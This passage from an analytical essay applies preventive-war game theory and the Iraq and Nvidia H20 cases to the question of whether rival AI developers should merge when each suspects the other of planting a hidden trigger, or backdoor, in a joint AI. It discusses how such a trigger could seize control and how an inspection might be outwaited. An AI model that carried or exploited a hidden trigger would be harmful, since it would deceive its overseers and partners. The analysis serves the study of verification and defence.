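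Better detection leads to more arming at first, because finding no evidence becomes more reassuring and the stronger state tolerates more risk before it attacks. Once detection is good enough to make arming unprofitable, both arming and war stop.

When wars are less destructive, more of them are mistaken. If p is 0.5 and W falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the chance of war drops from 67% to 60%, but the share of wars that are mistaken rises from a quarter to a half. Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effectively a preventive war stops a state from arming, the more likely it is to hit a state that wasn't arming.

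Paying the weaker state not to arm may fail too, even if the two states deal with each other for a long time and care a lot about the future. The payments have to be large enough to make arming unattractive, but payments that large give the stronger state a reason to fight now so it can stop paying.

### The Iraq War and its competing explanations

Debs and Monteiro apply the model to the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. In *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013), part of a debate on a political science blog, they argue that the attacks of 11 September 2001 made American leaders doubt that they would notice a threat in time. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, but their results were ambiguous. The United States expected to win a war easily, while Iraq's government would have been almost impossible to remove once it had nuclear weapons. After the invasion, it turned out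 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction.

North Korea did have a nuclear programme, but the United States did not invade. Debs and Monteiro argue that this was because North Korea could do enormous damage with conventional weapons, and because American options against it were already limited, so a bomb would change less.

The political scientist David Lake replied with three objections. Saddam Hussein could have tried to prove that he had no such weapons, but he deliberately obscured the truth, apparently to deter Iran and rebels at home. Nearly all American officials were convinced that Iraq was developing the weapons, so they weren't uncertain. They also badly underestimated the cost of war because they ignored the cost of governing Iraq afterwards.

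Debs and Monteiro answered that officials had not been certain Iraq was arming but couldn't rule it out. They accepted that errors and multiple audiences played a part, but thought the war could have happened without them. Their answer seems right about the model but leaves some doubt about the case of Iraq. A commenter on Kocher's article went further than Lake and argued that the uncertainty was a pretext. A party that wants to leave a merger for other reasons could likewise claim to suspect a trigger, and nobody could prove the claim was insincere.

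*When Deterrence Fails* (Schram 2020) offers another reason for Saddam's risky behaviour. When Iraq turned inspectors away in 1998, the United States bombed its weapons facilities for only four days. Saddam may have concluded that the next response would be just as limited. In Schram's model, a state that becomes better at limited attacks can end up worse off, because its rival no longer expects an all-out war and so takes more risks.

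Mild responses to a discovered trigger could have a similar effect. If the partner only ends the merger, the holder gets 30 from separate development instead of 10. At *a* = 0.9, the chance of discovery needed to deter planting then rises from 0.44 to about 0.62, so a test that finds 60% of triggers would no longer be enough.

Schram also notes that Saddam had an ordinary reason to refuse inspections. Saddam feared that inspectors would record details of his weapons that his enemies could use. A company might similarly refuse an audit to protect its trade secrets, so a refusal is only weak evidence of a trigger.

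### From preventive war to refusing a merger

A party that refuses to merge is also acting early against a possible trigger it can't see. It has to decide before it hands over its assets, much as the stronger state has to attack before the weapons arrive.

The models are similar enough to have the same main result. Suppose that only one side can plant a trigger, that planting is free and that *a* is 0.9. Before handing over its assets, the other side runs a test with no false alarms. If it finds a trigger, it ends the talks and the side that planted it gets 10. If it finds nothing, it can merge or walk away, and walking away leaves each side with 30. It has to walk away fairly often even when it finds nothing, because otherwise planting would be more profitable than honesty.

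If a test finds 20% of triggers, the two sides merge after only about 19% of clean results. If it finds 40%, they merge after about 71%. If it finds more than 44%, nobody plants a trigger and the merger always goes ahead. Without a test, the two sides never merge, as the unravelling argument predicts.

Refusing a merger is much less destructive than a war. In the illustrative payoffs, each side loses 20 points by refusing, and the parties can change their minds next year. Because refusing does less damage, parties will probably do it on weaker evidence, so more refusals will be mistaken. These mistakes will also be harder to learn from. After the invasion of Iraq, it eventually became clear that there were no weapons to find, but after a refused merger there is no joint AI to examine.

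### When being suspected is an advantage

Suspicion can protect the suspected party. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power facing a small one that may have secretly acquired advanced weapons. The big power's leader may be a dove who would attack only to remove a dangerous arsenal, a hawk who attacks in any case, or an opportunist who attacks if the small power seems unarmed. Inspections always reveal whether the small power has the weapons, but it can refuse them.

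If a small power's weapons were always public, an unarmed small power would have to fear every opportunist, so it would try to arm. If the big power can't tell whether the small power is armed, some opportunists hold back. This "deterrence by doubt" partly replaces real weapons. Suppose a weapons programme costs 2 and has an even chance of producing weapons worth 10 in a war. If the weapons stay secret, the programme is worthwhile only if the chance of being attacked is above 40%. If doubt keeps the chance below that, the small power is better off not trying to arm.

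Baliga and Sjöström explain why armed and unarmed small powers can both stay silent about whether they have weapons. If a state showed off its weapons, the big power might conclude that it is the kind of state that would share them with terrorists, and attack for that reason. Without that risk, armed states might be expected to reveal their weapons, which would expose those that stayed silent as unarmed.

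When weapons are neither very cheap nor very expensive, every type of big-power leader can benefit from this ambiguity. The small power may not benefit, because some opportunists will mistakenly attack it when it is armed. Iraq is an example of both the danger and the appeal of ambiguity. Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but he refused to remove all doubt because he thought the truth would encourage his enemies to attack.

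The protection doesn't apply before a merger, because a reason to hold back can deter a potential attacker but doesn't give a potential partner a reason to join. If *q* is 0.5 and a trigger always succeeds, the honest partner expects 25 from merging, so the suspected party has to compensate it. Giving the partner 5 points in advance would be enough, and would leave an honest suspect with 45. Promising a larger share later would take more. The share would have to be 60, because the partner collects it only if the suspect is honest, and a suspect planning a seizure could make the same promise without intending to keep it.

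After a merger, suspicion of a trigger could sometimes deter cheating. In the earlier example, secretly diverting computing time raises a party's payoff from 50 to 65. If that party fears its partner would notice and retaliate with a trigger that works 90% of the time, cheating stops being worthwhile once *q* is above 0.25. This works only if the partner would use the trigger solely in retaliation, because good behaviour offers no protection against a partner that would seize control regardless.

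### China's questions about the H20 chip

China's internet regulator summoned the American chip company Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export restrictions. According to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025), the regulator asserted that tracking and remote shutdown technologies built into the chip amounted to a backdoor vulnerability. It offered no public proof. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator asked Nvidia for explanations and supporting material, and that some US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in advanced chips sold abroad. There was therefore reason to worry about future chips even if the H20 had no backdoor.

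CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reported Nvidia's denial that its chips have backdoors that would allow remote access or control. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia also argued that chips should never have such features. But a denial can't settle the matter, since a company that had built a backdoor would deny it too. Nvidia could try to reassure the regulator by revealing more of the chip's design, but that might expose valuable secrets and still not prove that nothing was hidden.

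The effect on purchases is hard to separate from the effects of other causes. The United States had blocked H20 sales until about two weeks before the summons. In November 2025, Nvidia's finance chief said that large H20 orders had not come in, and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips did not disappear, though. *NVIDIA H200 AI Chips Slipped Past US Bans Into Chinese Military University* (Leong, 2026) describes procurement records showing that a university with close ties to military research had acquired the more powerful H200. Few buyers have more reason to fear an American backdoor. The university may have accepted the risk because it had no equally good alternative. This fits the merger formula, in which a poor fallback makes more doubt acceptable. A buyer can also disconnect a chip from outside networks, but two rivals can't isolate a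 joint AI without losing much of its value.

### Smaller, reversible and better supervised mergers

Merging only some assets lets rivals tolerate more suspicion only if it reduces the possible loss by a larger proportion than the gain. If they merge half of everything and this halves both, an honest party gains 10 if its partner is honest and loses 15 if it isn't, so the highest acceptable *q* is still 0.4. Rivals might instead jointly build an AI for medical research but keep it away from their weapons and power grids. If they would gain 10 from this and could lose only 10, they could accept a *q* of up to 0.5.

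A smaller merger may also make a trigger less tempting. At *a* = 0.9, using a trigger in the full merger gains the holder 32 points. If that gain shrinks in proportion to the merger, but the effort and risk of planting always take away 10 points, nobody would plant a trigger in a merger less than about a third of the full size. The rivals could then expand the merger gradually, but a patient holder might wait until it was large enough to make a trigger worth planting, so each expansion needs its own inspection, whatever the earlier record.

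In a reversible merger, each side keeps enough independent capacity to recover from a betrayal. Suppose this capacity guarantees the honest party 20 points after a seizure and costs each side 5 points to maintain. The honest joint payoff falls to 45, and the highest acceptable *q* becomes

(45 − 30) / (45 − 20) = 0.6

If the capacity costs 15 points, the limit is 0.33, lower than with no protection. The cost could easily be that high, because the rivals would have to keep paying for research teams and data centres that the merger was supposed to make unnecessary. Reversibility also weakens the merger as a commitment, just as two states that merge to avoid a war don't gain much safety if each keeps its own army so that it can leave.

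The parties could instead make the construction harder to tamper with, for example by jointly generating the random numbers they use in training. Each side chooses a number and gives the other a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the number without revealing it. They then reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither side can control the result as long as the other chose its number at random. But whoever reveals last learns the result first and might refuse to continue if it is unfavourable, so the agreement should treat a refusal as a breach.

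Joint randomness blocks only one way of planting a trigger, and the parties still need proof that the training used the agreed numbers. Suppose providing that proof lowers each side's honest payoff by 8 points, to 42. The highest acceptable *q* then drops from 0.4 to about 0.29, so the safeguard is useful only if it reduces suspicion enough to offset that drop.

Suppose *q* starts at 0.5 and half of that suspicion concerns tampering with the random numbers. If every party that would have tampered with them gives up, *q* falls to 0.25 and the merger can go ahead. If half of those parties find another route, *q* falls only to about 0.38 and the rivals stay apart. Expensive safeguards therefore work best when they also cover the data, the code and the people, but this broader coverage would require each side to reveal more of its methods to its rival.
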